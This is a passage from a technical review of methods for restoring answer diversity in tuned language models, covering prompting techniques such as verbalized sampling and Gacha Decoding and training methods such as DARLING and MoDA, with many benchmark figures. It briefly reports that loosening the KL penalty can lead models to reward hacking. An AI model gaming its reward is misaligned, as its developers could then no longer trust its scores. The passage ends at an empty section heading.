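Splitting the 50 answers between two good models was less reliable. When Liu and colleagues picked the pair using the test scores, coverage on the real-conversation prompts rose to 25.6%, but when they used training data, it stayed at 23.8%. On the hand-picked prompts, pooling was slightly worse than using the best single model, whichever way they picked the pair. Giving the second model half the requests leaves fewer answers from the first, so pooling helps only if the second adds good answers that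 the first would have missed. The best possible choice of two models for each prompt would score 35.8%, but the trained router reached only 26.7% with two.

Changing what a model reads can change its answers more than switching to a different model. In one test in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT's answers had a similarity of 0.78 to Qwen3 4B's ordinary answers, while Qwen3 4B's own answers had a similarity of only 0.68 to its ordinary ones when it was given unusual source material.

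Anyone who pools models should collect their answers separately. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, models that read and responded to one another converged in meaning over 200 to 1,000 rounds, though their wording continued to vary. Thirteen interventions, including changes to the mix of models or roles, did not reliably restore the variety in meaning.

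## Getting distinct answers by prompting and outside randomness

A tuned model can usually produce many more answers than it gives when it gets the same request repeatedly. Some prompting methods draw out more of them by showing the model its earlier answers so it can avoid repeating them. Others use a random number generator to change what the model reads or which of its ideas it has to follow. None of these methods changes the model's weights, and the answers they collect don't show how often the model would give each one to the original question.

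### Asking for a list

Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt, both from separate requests and from lists. The highest diversity coverage for a single model was 18.5% with separate requests and 23.8% when the prompt asked for every answer the model could think of. For a model picked at random, the number of different answers among the 50 was 13.7 with separate requests and 27.8 with lists.

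Listing lowered the average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers got worse further down the list. On the hand-picked prompts, listed answers were about a third as long as single ones. When asked for everything they could think of, models wrote an average of only 4 to 14 answers per reply, so reaching 50 took several lists, and answers could repeat across them.

The best length for a list depends on the kind of answer. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried lengths from 8 to 256 and found that 32 worked best for chat answers and image descriptions, and 8 for stories. Even eight stories at a time was too many for Claude Opus 4.8. When it was asked for one story at a time, 80% of its stories had at least 95% of the average quality of stories requested that way. Only 19% of its listed stories met the same threshold.

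A dice test by Zhang and colleagues shows why frequencies in lists should be interpreted carefully. They collected 600 rolls from Gemini 2.5 Pro in lists of five. Four faces came up 120 times each, another 117 times and the last only 3 times. The model must therefore have given five different faces in almost every list, nearly always leaving out the same one. Five real dice all land on different faces in about 9% of throws.

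### Asking again in the same conversation

A user can also ask for one answer, then another, as many times as needed. Each answer gets its own reply, but the requests have to run one after the other, and the model has to process a longer conversation each time.

The table gives averages over the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The scores for poems, stories and jokes are mean embedding distances on a scale of 0 to 100, from 30 answers per prompt. The last column is the share of known correct answers that appeared in 100 attempts at questions such as "Name a US state".

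| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Known answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 10% |
| Asking again | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 51% |
| Lists | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 64% |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 67% |

Asking again was better than separate requests and worse than lists on all four tasks. The results depended heavily on the model. On the questions with known answers, asking again covered 68% with DeepSeek-R1 but only 20% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet covered 60% when it wrote lists.

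### Verbalized sampling

In verbalized sampling, the model lists several answers and gives a probability for each. The system prompt asks for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each in its own tags with its text and probability. A variant asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. The user's request follows unchanged. The model can also reason before it writes the list, or write five more responses in a later turn.

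Zhang and colleagues justify the method by arguing that different prompts collapse to different modes. Suppose tuning has made a model so predictable, through typicality bias or anything else, that it always gives the same reply to a given prompt. It will then tell the same joke whenever it is asked for one. If it is asked for five, it will always give the same list, but someone who picks from that list at random will get each joke a fifth of the time. If the model also gives a probability for each joke, picking in proportion to those probabilities could reproduce any distribution over the five jokes, including the base model's.

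The last step of the proof assumes, without showing, that a tuned model would state the base model's probabilities. It shows only that picks made with those probabilities will match the base model. The argument also applies only if someone uses the stated probabilities to choose an answer. In the tests in the table, the researchers pooled all the listed answers without weighting them, so the argument can't explain why verbalized sampling scored higher than lists there.

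The paper's main result is that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as separate requests. Plain lists achieved 59% to 89% of that gain, depending on the task. Verbalized sampling was 1.06 times as varied as plain lists for jokes and about 1.2 times as varied for poems and stories.

People who rated pairs of outputs saw a similar difference for jokes, but not for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), stories scored 2.74 from separate requests, 2.76 from lists and 3.06 from verbalized sampling. In one example, separate requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at the turntables.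 The raters saw only 30 pairs per method for each task, all from one model, so the differences are uncertain.

The researchers also report that verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in poems by Tülu 3 70B after DPO. On the same embedding measure, the base model scored 45.4, while the tuned model scored 10.8 with separate requests and about 30 with verbalized sampling. The measure ignores quality, so some of the base model's 45.4 may come from poor or off-topic text.

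Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Factual accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts, and the rate at which models refused harmful requests fell by less than one percentage point.

### What the stated probabilities mean

In the US-states test, Zhang and colleagues asked two models to list every possible answer with its probability, then averaged the probabilities over ten trials. They compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the web counts, which is lower for a closer match, was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Giving every state the same probability would score 0.44, and the models' answers to separate requests scored 16.2 and 14.9.

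The stated probabilities therefore resemble the web counts and don't describe the model's own answers, since Claude 4 Sonnet named California in 95% of separate requests. The web counts also don't show what a base model would answer. They rank Washington third, ahead of Texas, presumably because they include mentions of the capital city and the president. The test shows that a model can estimate how prominent each state is in written text, which it may have learned the way it learns other facts, without any access to its own earlier distribution.

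Other results suggest that the numbers matter little as measurements. The researchers tried seven definitions, including "confidence" and "perplexity", and none was clearly best overall. They also simulated conversations in which one person persuades another to donate to charity, and measured the gap between simulated and real donations on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When the program weighted the model's candidate replies by their stated probabilities, the gap was 0.246. When it ignored the probabilities and picked at random, the gap was 0.198. (The weighted version always used five candidates, while in the other the model chose how many to write, so the comparison isn't exact.)

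The probabilities do work as an instruction. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep every probability below a threshold, lower thresholds produced more varied poems, stories and jokes. A writer can use the threshold to ask for stranger ideas, but shouldn't read a stated 0.07 as a prediction that the idea would come up in 7 of 100 separate requests. (A stated probability that an answer is correct is a measure of confidence, which raises separate questions.)

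### Why plain lists sometimes do better

Geng and colleagues found that plain lists scored higher than verbalized sampling on chat prompts and image descriptions, but mostly scored lower on stories. They used Vendi scores, which measure diversity, and counted only answers with at least 95% of the average quality of the same model's ordinary answers to that prompt. For stories, they averaged separate scores for eight attributes, such as genre, setting and narrator.

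| Model | Chat, lists | Chat, verbalized | Stories, lists | Stories, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.3 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Inkling Large | 13.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

They suggest that lists did better than in the earlier study because they tuned list length and collected far more answers per prompt, 256 or 512 instead of 30. The two studies also used different measures. Zhang and colleagues used mean embedding distance, which can miss a large difference between two sets of answers that are both fairly varied.

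The wording of the prompts probably matters too. The list prompt in the later study asked for meaningfully distinct responses that covered the full range of good possibilities, while the verbalized prompt asked for random samples from the distribution. A model can follow the second instruction literally and still repeat answers. List length also differed for Inkling. Its plain chat lists had 32 answers, but verbalized sampling used lists of 8 on every task because the model wrote too few answers when asked for more.

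Verbalized sampling's advantage on stories may come from the length target in its prompt rather than from the probabilities. The prompt asked for about 400 words per story, because without a target the model wrote one-sentence snippets. The list prompt didn't specify a length. Before the quality filter, the listed stories were more varied than the verbalized ones for three of the four models and equally varied for GPT-5.5, but far fewer of them passed the filter. A fair test would give both prompts the same length target.

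On this evidence, asking for a plain list and explicitly requesting variety is the better starting point for short answers. Zhang and colleagues still have the better evidence for small sets of stories and poems, where verbalized sampling did better on both their automatic scores and their human ratings.

### Random personas

Persona prompting sends each request separately and tells the model to answer each one as a different person. In the version Geng and colleagues tested, a program picks each persona at random from a large collection of invented Americans. The prompt tells the model to treat the persona as the author, not as a character in the story, and to let it shape both the style and the choices the task leaves open.

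On stories, personas were the most effective of the older methods for three of the four models, while verbalized sampling did better for GPT-5.5. With Opus 4.8, personas scored 8.4, compared with 5.5 for separate requests without them. Each story gets a full reply, so quality suffers less than in a list. Personas helped less in chat with GPT-5.5, raising the score only from 1.9 to 3.2.

Personas make answers more varied only where different authors would make different choices. A retired welder and a young accountant may set a story in different places, but both may still compare time to a river. The mix of answers also depends on which personas are used. If most are engineers, topics that engineers favour will come up more often, but that isn't evidence of the model's own preferences.

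### Random strings as seeds

Language models are poor at following instructions to give answers with set probabilities. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, asked GPT-4o to answer "heads" with a probability of 30% and "tails" with a probability of 70%. Its score matched that of a model that answers "tails" to all 1,000 requests. Their method tells the model to write a random string first, then use it to choose.

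Suppose the model has to pick rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, and writes the string "kQ7z". The character codes are 107, 81, 55 and 122, which add to 365, and dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. If 0 means rock, 1 means paper and 2 means scissors, the answer is scissors. Changing the "z" to "y" would make the answer paper. For the biased coin, the model could divide the sum by 10 and answer "heads" when the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Models devised procedures like these by themselves, and often used more complicated arithmetic when the probabilities were unequal.

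The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. For M equally likely options and n independently chosen characters, Misaki and Akiba prove that the distance between the distribution of choices and an even one is at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) × 2d₁ × 2d₂ × … × 2dₙ

plus an error that shrinks as the number of trials grows. Each d measures how unevenly one character's remainders are spread, from 0 for a perfectly even spread. If there are three options and every d is 0.2, the bound is 0.28 for one character and 0.007 for five. The biases of individual characters largely cancel out when the model adds them up, provided that most values of d are below 0.5. Another of their theorems allows the characters to depend on each other, but requires a randomly chosen hash function instead of a simple sum.

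The method worked well for explicit choices. When DeepSeek-R1 chose among three equally likely options, the divergence from the target fell from 0.106 to 0.005, compared with 0.003 for an ordinary random number generator with the same number of draws. In rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that exploit patterns, the model roughly broke even with the method but lost when it was only told to play randomly.

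Open-ended answers are harder because the model has to use the string to select an idea. It usually lists some options and uses the string to pick one. For creative tasks, it more often sets up a template and picks each part separately. On the hand-picked prompts of *NoveltyBench*, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.2 different answers out of eight with this method, compared with 4.7 when the prompt simply asked for a diverse answer. A simpler change, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, achieved part of that gain, with 5.6 different answers and a slightly higher score for overall usefulness.

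Geng and colleagues used the same prompt but supplied the random string from outside, and they found smaller gains. For chat answers from GPT-5.5, the score rose only from 1.94 to 2.05. One possible explanation is that random strings spread eight answers over the model's usual ideas but add few new ones, so they help less when 256 answers are collected per prompt, as they were here. The models and measures also differed.

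The method can fail if the model does the arithmetic wrong, which is more likely in models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, or if it takes a shortcut. QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character of its string, so any bias in that character also biased the answer. A string that the model writes itself varies only if its tokens are sampled, because greedy decoding would produce the same string for every identical request.

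### Sampling a plan before the answer

In Intent Factored Generation, which Ahmed and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model first samples a short plan or a few keywords at a high temperature. A second request at an ordinary temperature turns the plan into an answer. If z is the plan, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | z, x)

where the sum runs over all possible plans. Garbled wording does less harm in a list of keywords than in a finished story, so this puts the randomness where it is safer. But the plan still comes from the model's own concentrated distribution. If 90% of its plans for a story involve a broken romance, most of the stories will too.

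Geng and colleagues tested their own version with a temperature of 1.2 for the plans. On chat prompts, GPT-OSS 120B scored 3.4 with plans and 2.6 without. On stories, it did slightly worse with plans (5.9) than without (6.3), and the results for Inkling were similar. The method can't be used as designed on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, because users can't change either model's temperature while it is reasoning.

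### How Gacha Decoding works

Gacha Decoding, which Geng and colleagues published in October 2026, also plans before writing, but a random number generator makes the decisions. The name comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy. Here is how it might handle the prompt "Write a short story about two neighbours":

1. The model lists up to four questions that the prompt leaves open, starting with those that depend least on the others. They might be where the story takes place, who the neighbours are, what comes between them and who narrates.
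2. The model lists at least 32 possible settings. The generator picks one with equal probability, say a research station in Antarctica.
3. The model lists at least 32 pairs of neighbours who would fit that station. The generator picks a glaciologist and a cook.
4. The model and the generator settle the remaining two questions in the same way, with every earlier choice in view. The conflict might be over a stolen radio, and the narrator might be the cook's replacement.
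5. The model proposes eight overall approaches that fit all these choices, and the generator picks one.
6. In a fresh context, the model writes the story from the prompt and the chosen plan. If a choice conflicts with the user's request, the prompt tells the model to drop the choice.

Four lists of 32 options and one of 8 allow more than eight million paths from a single set of questions, though many would lead to similar stories. Each choice also changes the later options. For example, a list of conflicts between neighbours in general would probably not include a stolen radio at a polar station.

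The table compares the methods on Opus 4.8, with 256 answers per prompt and the same quality filter as before. The last column is counted from the published prompts, assuming that every list is complete.

| Method | Chat | Stories | Images | Calls for 256 chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 1.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 256 |
| Random string | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 256 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 8 |
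| Random persona | 5.5 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 256 |
| Lists | 7.9 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 1,792 |

Gacha Decoding had the highest score on all three tasks for each of the four models in the main comparison. When the prompt requested a horror story about a Singapore apartment building, it produced several stories in the second person, while the other methods produced none in 256 attempts. Its stories also received higher quality ratings than separately requested ones (17.3 versus 15.2 out of 20). On chat prompts, however, a language model judged only 80% of Gacha Decoding's answers valid, compared with 95% of separately requested answers.

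The story scores may make Gacha Decoding look better than it is. The prompts for every method named the eight attributes that the researchers would measure, but only Gacha Decoding turns such attributes directly into random choices. The chat and image scores don't have this problem.

### Why the random choice has to come from outside

Geng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the result on Opus 4.8 with 128 answers per prompt.

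| Version | Chat | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Model picks from its own lists | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Model makes each decision without a list | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Model lists complete plans | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Model lists options without seeing earlier choices | 8.0 | 8.4 |

When the model had to choose at random from its own lists, the chat score fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model tended to pick from the middle of the list. So a prompt that tells a model to brainstorm 30 ideas and choose one at random leaves much of the variety in the list unused. A person can fix this by rolling dice to choose the idea.

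Gacha Decoding lost little under greedy decoding, where the model's own sampling adds no variety. For Qwen3.5 27B, Gacha Decoding's chat score fell from 11.3 to 10.6, while the score for plain lists fell from 11.0 to 5.3. Each request for a list returns the same list, so asking four times for 32 answers gives at most 32 different answers. Persona prompting also lost little, because its variety comes from outside the model.

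### The cost in extra calls

Each chat answer or story takes seven calls to the model: one to plan the questions, four to list options, one to list approaches and one to write. Image descriptions use six questions instead of four, so they take nine calls. The model has to list at least 104 options before it writes each chat answer.

Geng and colleagues describe the method as more efficient than lists because about 55 of its answers are as varied as 256 listed ones. This comparison counts finished answers rather than model calls. Producing the 55 answers takes 385 calls, while producing 256 listed answers takes 8, although each of those replies is long. They don't compare the methods using equal amounts of compute.

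Lists may therefore be the better choice for short answers on a limited budget. With Qwen3.5 27B at ordinary temperature, lists scored 11.0 for variety on chat prompts, close to Gacha Decoding's 11.3. On stories, lists scored only 2.7, compared with 9.3 for Gacha Decoding.

For longer pieces, a method that takes fewer calls is to have the model list complete plans, pick one at random, and have the model write it up in a separate request. This can take as few as two calls per answer. In the tests on Opus 4.8, it scored 72% as high as the full method on chat and 81% as high on stories. Reusing one list of plans for several stories would take even fewer calls, but would limit the stories to the ideas on that list.

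### What prompting can recover

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from the Artificial Hivemind results that the loss of variety had to be solved in training, and Karouzos and colleagues argue that the loss lies in a model's weights. If these claims mean that prompting can't change how a model answers the original prompt, they are true by definition. A new prompt has its own distribution of answers and doesn't change the distribution for the original prompt, so someone who types an ordinary request for a coffee joke will still get the usual joke.

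The results suggest that a tuned model can still produce the missing answers. In the Tülu test, the diversity of separately requested poems fell from 20.8 after SFT to 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it was about 30 after both stages. DPO seems to have changed which poems the model wrote by default much more than which poems it could write.

Prompting didn't close the whole gap, though. After SFT, even verbalized sampling scored well below the base model's 45.4. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, brainstorming and listing didn't close it for stories either.

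Those prompts left the choice of ideas to the model, which lowered Opus 4.8's score on stories by about a third in the Gacha test. An outside random choice might therefore have narrowed the gap. Model size also had opposite effects in the two studies. In the *Annotations* study, larger tuned models wrote less varied stories even after brainstorming, whereas with Gacha Decoding, Qwen3.5 models that followed instructions better gave more varied answers. Geng and colleagues didn't compare these results with base models, so it isn't known whether the method makes a tuned model's answers as varied as its base model's.

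Picking uniformly from a list wouldn't restore the base model's frequencies, because a uniform pick gives every option the same chance, whether the base model would have produced it half the time or once in a thousand samples.

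## Training models to keep their variety

Training can make a model's answers more varied without changing the prompt, so someone who repeatedly asks for a coffee joke may get a different one each time. Researchers have tried changing the example answers, the preference pairs, the reward, and the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The most informative tests sample separate answers to the same prompt, compare their meaning rather than their wording, and use tasks that were not in the training data.

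### Separating the choice of content from the writing

Supervised fine-tuning passes on the narrowness of its example answers, and Schaffelder and Gatt found that examples from several sources preserve more breadth. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes a way to keep breadth even when the examples are narrow. If z is a short description of an answer's content, the goal is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

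where the sum runs over all possible descriptions. R, the choice of content, comes from pretraining, and Q, the way of answering, comes from post-training. The method has three steps:

1. Before pretraining, another language model writes tags for each chunk of text, such as "ACTION: departure". The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
2. In fine-tuning, the tags for each example answer stand between the prompt and the answer. The loss ignores them, so the model learns to write an answer that fits its tags but gets no training in which tags to choose.
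3. In use, the model writes its own tags and then an answer to match.

The table shows the results for "Once upon a time" stories, measured by the average entropy of labels such as genre and location.

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the gap closed | 73% | 56% | 85% |

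The models were fine-tuned on general instructions, not on this task. Their answers to three sets of chat prompts also became more varied. Their average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within 1.4 percentage points of that of models trained with ordinary SFT. At the same judged quality, the annotated models' stories were more varied, but models this small write poorly with either kind of training. For example, one story opens with a soaring crime rate and a decline in "the medical field".

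The main drawback is that developers have to start adding the tags during pretraining. Adding them only during fine-tuning gave about as much variety as ordinary SFT. The tags also have to be present when the model answers. Without them, the 2.5B model scored only 7.01.

### Preferring rare good answers

DPO usually trains a model to prefer the best-scoring answer over the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but trains the model to prefer the rarest high-scoring answer over the most common low-scoring one.

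Suppose a reward model scores 100 coffee jokes between 2 and 8, and the threshold is 30% of that range, or 1.8 points. The preferred answer must then score at least 6.2, and the rejected answer at most 3.8. If the joke about the police report scores 8, DPO uses it as the preferred answer. The new method might instead use a joke about a latte in therapy that scores 6.5, and reject the most predictable of the weak jokes. Rejecting a common answer also avoids DPO's squeezing effect, which comes from lowering the probability of answers that are already rare.

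The researchers measured rarity using the model's own probabilities, word frequencies or a language model as judge. In their first test, they asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. They counted the different values of each attribute as a share of the valid replies. The average share was 8.5% after DPO with fresh samples during training and 54.1% after the new method, with a slightly higher quality score. The second share is more than six times the first, and the "45.6% more diversity" that the paper reports is the difference in percentage points. For comparison, GPT-4o gave about 255 different first names in 10,000 replies. The training and the test used the same single prompt, so this result shows only that the method can widen one distribution.

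A second test used new story titles and asked for five keywords per title. The keywords were 74.6% more varied than after DPO, and their reward was 6.4% lower. When an untrained Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the gain shrank to 15% more distinct words, with a reward about 2% lower. The variety scores count words, so they don't measure how much the plots differed.

### Multiplying quality by distinctness

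Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is

quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

An answer that means the same as four of the other seven keeps three-sevenths of its quality score.

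The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows the number of distinct answers out of ten on *NoveltyBench*, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of replies.

| Model and measure | Before training | Ordinary RL | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, different answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
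| Llama 3.3 70B, different answers | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |

Both quality and diversity improved, including on a creative-writing test that wasn't part of the training. The diversity result is not fully independent, because the reward classifier and the classifier that scores *NoveltyBench* were trained on the same human labels.

The maths results avoid that problem. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise equivalent solutions, and used DARLING to train Qwen3 base models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. On four sets of competition problems, DARLING's pass@1 was higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning by 3.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. Its pass@128 was higher by 7.6 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger.

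### Correcting for how common an answer already is

Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled group. For example, if a puzzle has several valid solutions and a model's eight attempts give solution A six times and solution B twice, the reward for each A is divided by 3/4 and the reward for each B by 1/4.

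| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled reward | 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 |
| Scaled reward minus the group average of 2 | −0.67 | +2 |

GRPO reinforces answers that beat the group's average. With ordinary rewards, all eight attempts equal the average, so nothing changes. With scaled rewards, B becomes more likely and A less likely. If a later group splits four to four, every scaled reward is 2, so neither answer is reinforced over the other. DARLING would also favor B here, since each A differs from two of the other seven attempts and each B from six.

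In the idealised version of the method, each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward, so an answer with a reward of 1 is twice as likely as one with a reward of 0.5.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles, each with a known list of valid solutions, then gave it new puzzles of the same kind and measured how much of each list it found.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With scaling |
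|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures seen from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 60.7% |

They also applied scaling to a small model that designs molecules. In 10,000 evaluations, it found 7,371 different molecules above a reward threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established method. They did not report whether the language model's general abilities changed.

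The gain depends on the settings. A solution that appears once in eight attempts has its reward multiplied by eight, which can make training unstable, so the method caps the multiplier. With groups of eight, lowering the cap to five raised the first score in the table from 27.5% to 42.0%. The 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of cap and group size, and the worst reached 17.6%. Scaling the reward also requires a way to recognise repeated answers. Without one, eight stories with the same plot but different wording would each count as one-eighth of the group and get the same multiplier.

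MARA, from GX-Chen and colleagues, corrects for the reference model's probabilities instead of the group's. It takes a good answer that the reference model often gives as an anchor, and raises the reward of other good answers that it gives less often. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how large the new reward has to be for a good answer y to become as likely as the anchor a:

new reward for y = R(a) + β log [p_ref(a) / p_ref(y)]

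In the earlier example, where the reference model used algebra 15 times as often as geometry, raising the reward for geometry from 1 to 1.27 makes the two equally likely at the optimum when β is 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models, on tasks with and without a checkable answer, and in a model that designs molecules. But the formula equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea that can be worded in more ways would still get more of the total probability.

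### Changing the penalty or adding a bonus

Other methods change the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) surveys attempts to remove it, vary it over time or replace it with another divergence. These changes can raise pass@k, but letting the model move further from the reference model often makes training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or a lower pass@1.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still tie the model to its starting version during training, but they change how. They compare the model with answers sampled from its starting version, using forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure. This penalises the model for dropping solutions that it used to give. On maths problems and database queries, both pass@1 and pass@k improved, and the method prevented the loss of skills outside the training tasks. It needed about as much computation as GRPO.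 Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited on hard problems, where the starting model has few good solutions to preserve.

An entropy bonus rewards randomness directly. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, training with this bonus still turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The bonus also did not prevent collapse in the grid experiments by Sinha and colleagues. In an experiment with four equally good regions, only the version with scaled rewards covered them all.

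*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards novelty at individual tokens. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state, and the model gets a larger bonus when the prediction error is larger. The bonus shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, and the model gets none for tokens that were already its first choice.

They tested Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on summaries and general instructions. For Gemma 2B's summaries, the score for distinct phrases was a third higher than with ordinary RLHF, and the reward was slightly higher. Their similarity in meaning fell only from 0.70 to 0.67, while the SFT model's summaries scored 0.54, so the bonus changed wording more than content. On MT-Bench, a separate set of test conversations, the models trained with the bonus gave better and more varied answers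 than the RLHF models.

### Teaching a model whole distributions

Fine-tuning can widen a model's answers if the examples come from wide distributions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 90 tasks of this kind, including different people's survey answers, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions. Each training text gives a task description, then several outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it minimises the loss by spreading probability over everything that fits. Predicting the later outputs trains it to adjust to examples. Making only one pass through the data limits memorisation.

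They trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average number of different valid outputs in 100 independent draws, across 22 tasks whose outputs a program can check.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The base models did almost as well when given three examples, so most of the benefit of tuning is that the model can give varied, valid outputs from a description alone. The content of the training data mattered as well as its format. With the same number of training texts, training on tasks that mostly have one right answer gave a yield of 12.7, compared with 21.8 for training on a sample of the varied tasks. These counts treat any difference in the text as a new output.

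People also judged the Gemma version's replies to open questions, and a classifier grouped them by meaning. On *NoveltyBench*'s hand-picked prompts, the version trained with Spectrum Tuning gave a larger number of different valid replies than either the base or the instruction-tuned model. On Infinity-Chat prompts, it did no better than the base model, partly because its replies often didn't meet requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues found that its general abilities were close to the base model's and worse than the instruction-tuned model's, so it can't directly replace an assistant.

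Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models only on requests for random numbers from stated distributions. One version of their method calculates the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the task is to pick a whole number from 1 to 20 with equal probability, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" with a probability of 11/20, because eleven of the numbers start with 1. After that, stopping and each of the ten possible second digits should have a probability of 1/11. The other version trains on many numbers drawn from the distribution.

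Both versions worked about equally well on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. On kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, they typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original size. The improvement also extended to answers in words. In a test with 102 requests for a random city, animal or similar item, and 100 draws for each request, the first version raised the number of different answers as a share of all draws from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B and from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B.

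The utility score on *NoveltyBench*, which combines quality and variety, improved for eight of the 12 models. GPT-OSS 20B gave a larger number of different answers, but its utility fell from 3.79 to 2.18. Scores on school maths problems also dropped substantially, possibly because the training used short replies without reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator when someone can write down the distribution, and their method when the possible answers are hard to list.

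### Training with numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains a single model to answer the same prompt in six roles. The system prompt contains only a role number, such as "You are role 1", and the model learns by itself what each role should do. The reward has one term for quality and another for the answer's distance from the most similar answer in any other role. The distance term counts only if the answer's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Without a role number, the model is meant to work as an ordinary assistant.

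The researchers also retrained the same model, Qwen3 8B, with DARLING and Diverse Preference Optimization. The table gives mean embedding distances without reasoning, and average accuracy on seven general tests.

| Method | Infinity-Chat | *NoveltyBench* | Scientific hypotheses | Future papers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 57.9% |
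| Diverse Preference Optimization | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 73.2% |

About a fifth of MoDA's training prompts came from Infinity-Chat, although the test used different ones. The gain in scientific hypotheses is better evidence of transfer, since the training data had little to do with them. In proposing future papers, variety hardly changed and quality fell slightly. DARLING scored high on that task, but its quality dropped from 4.25 to 2.33. Most of MoDA's rise in accuracy comes from two multiple-choice tests, so it may not reflect a broad improvement in ability. With reasoning on, MoDA's distance score on *NoveltyBench* rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

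With the same role prompts, MoDA's answers were 77% more varied than the original model's, so training added variety beyond what the role numbers alone produced. But the diversity tests used a different prompt for each role, so they don't show whether repeating the same request without roles would also get more varied answers.

### Gaming a reward for variety

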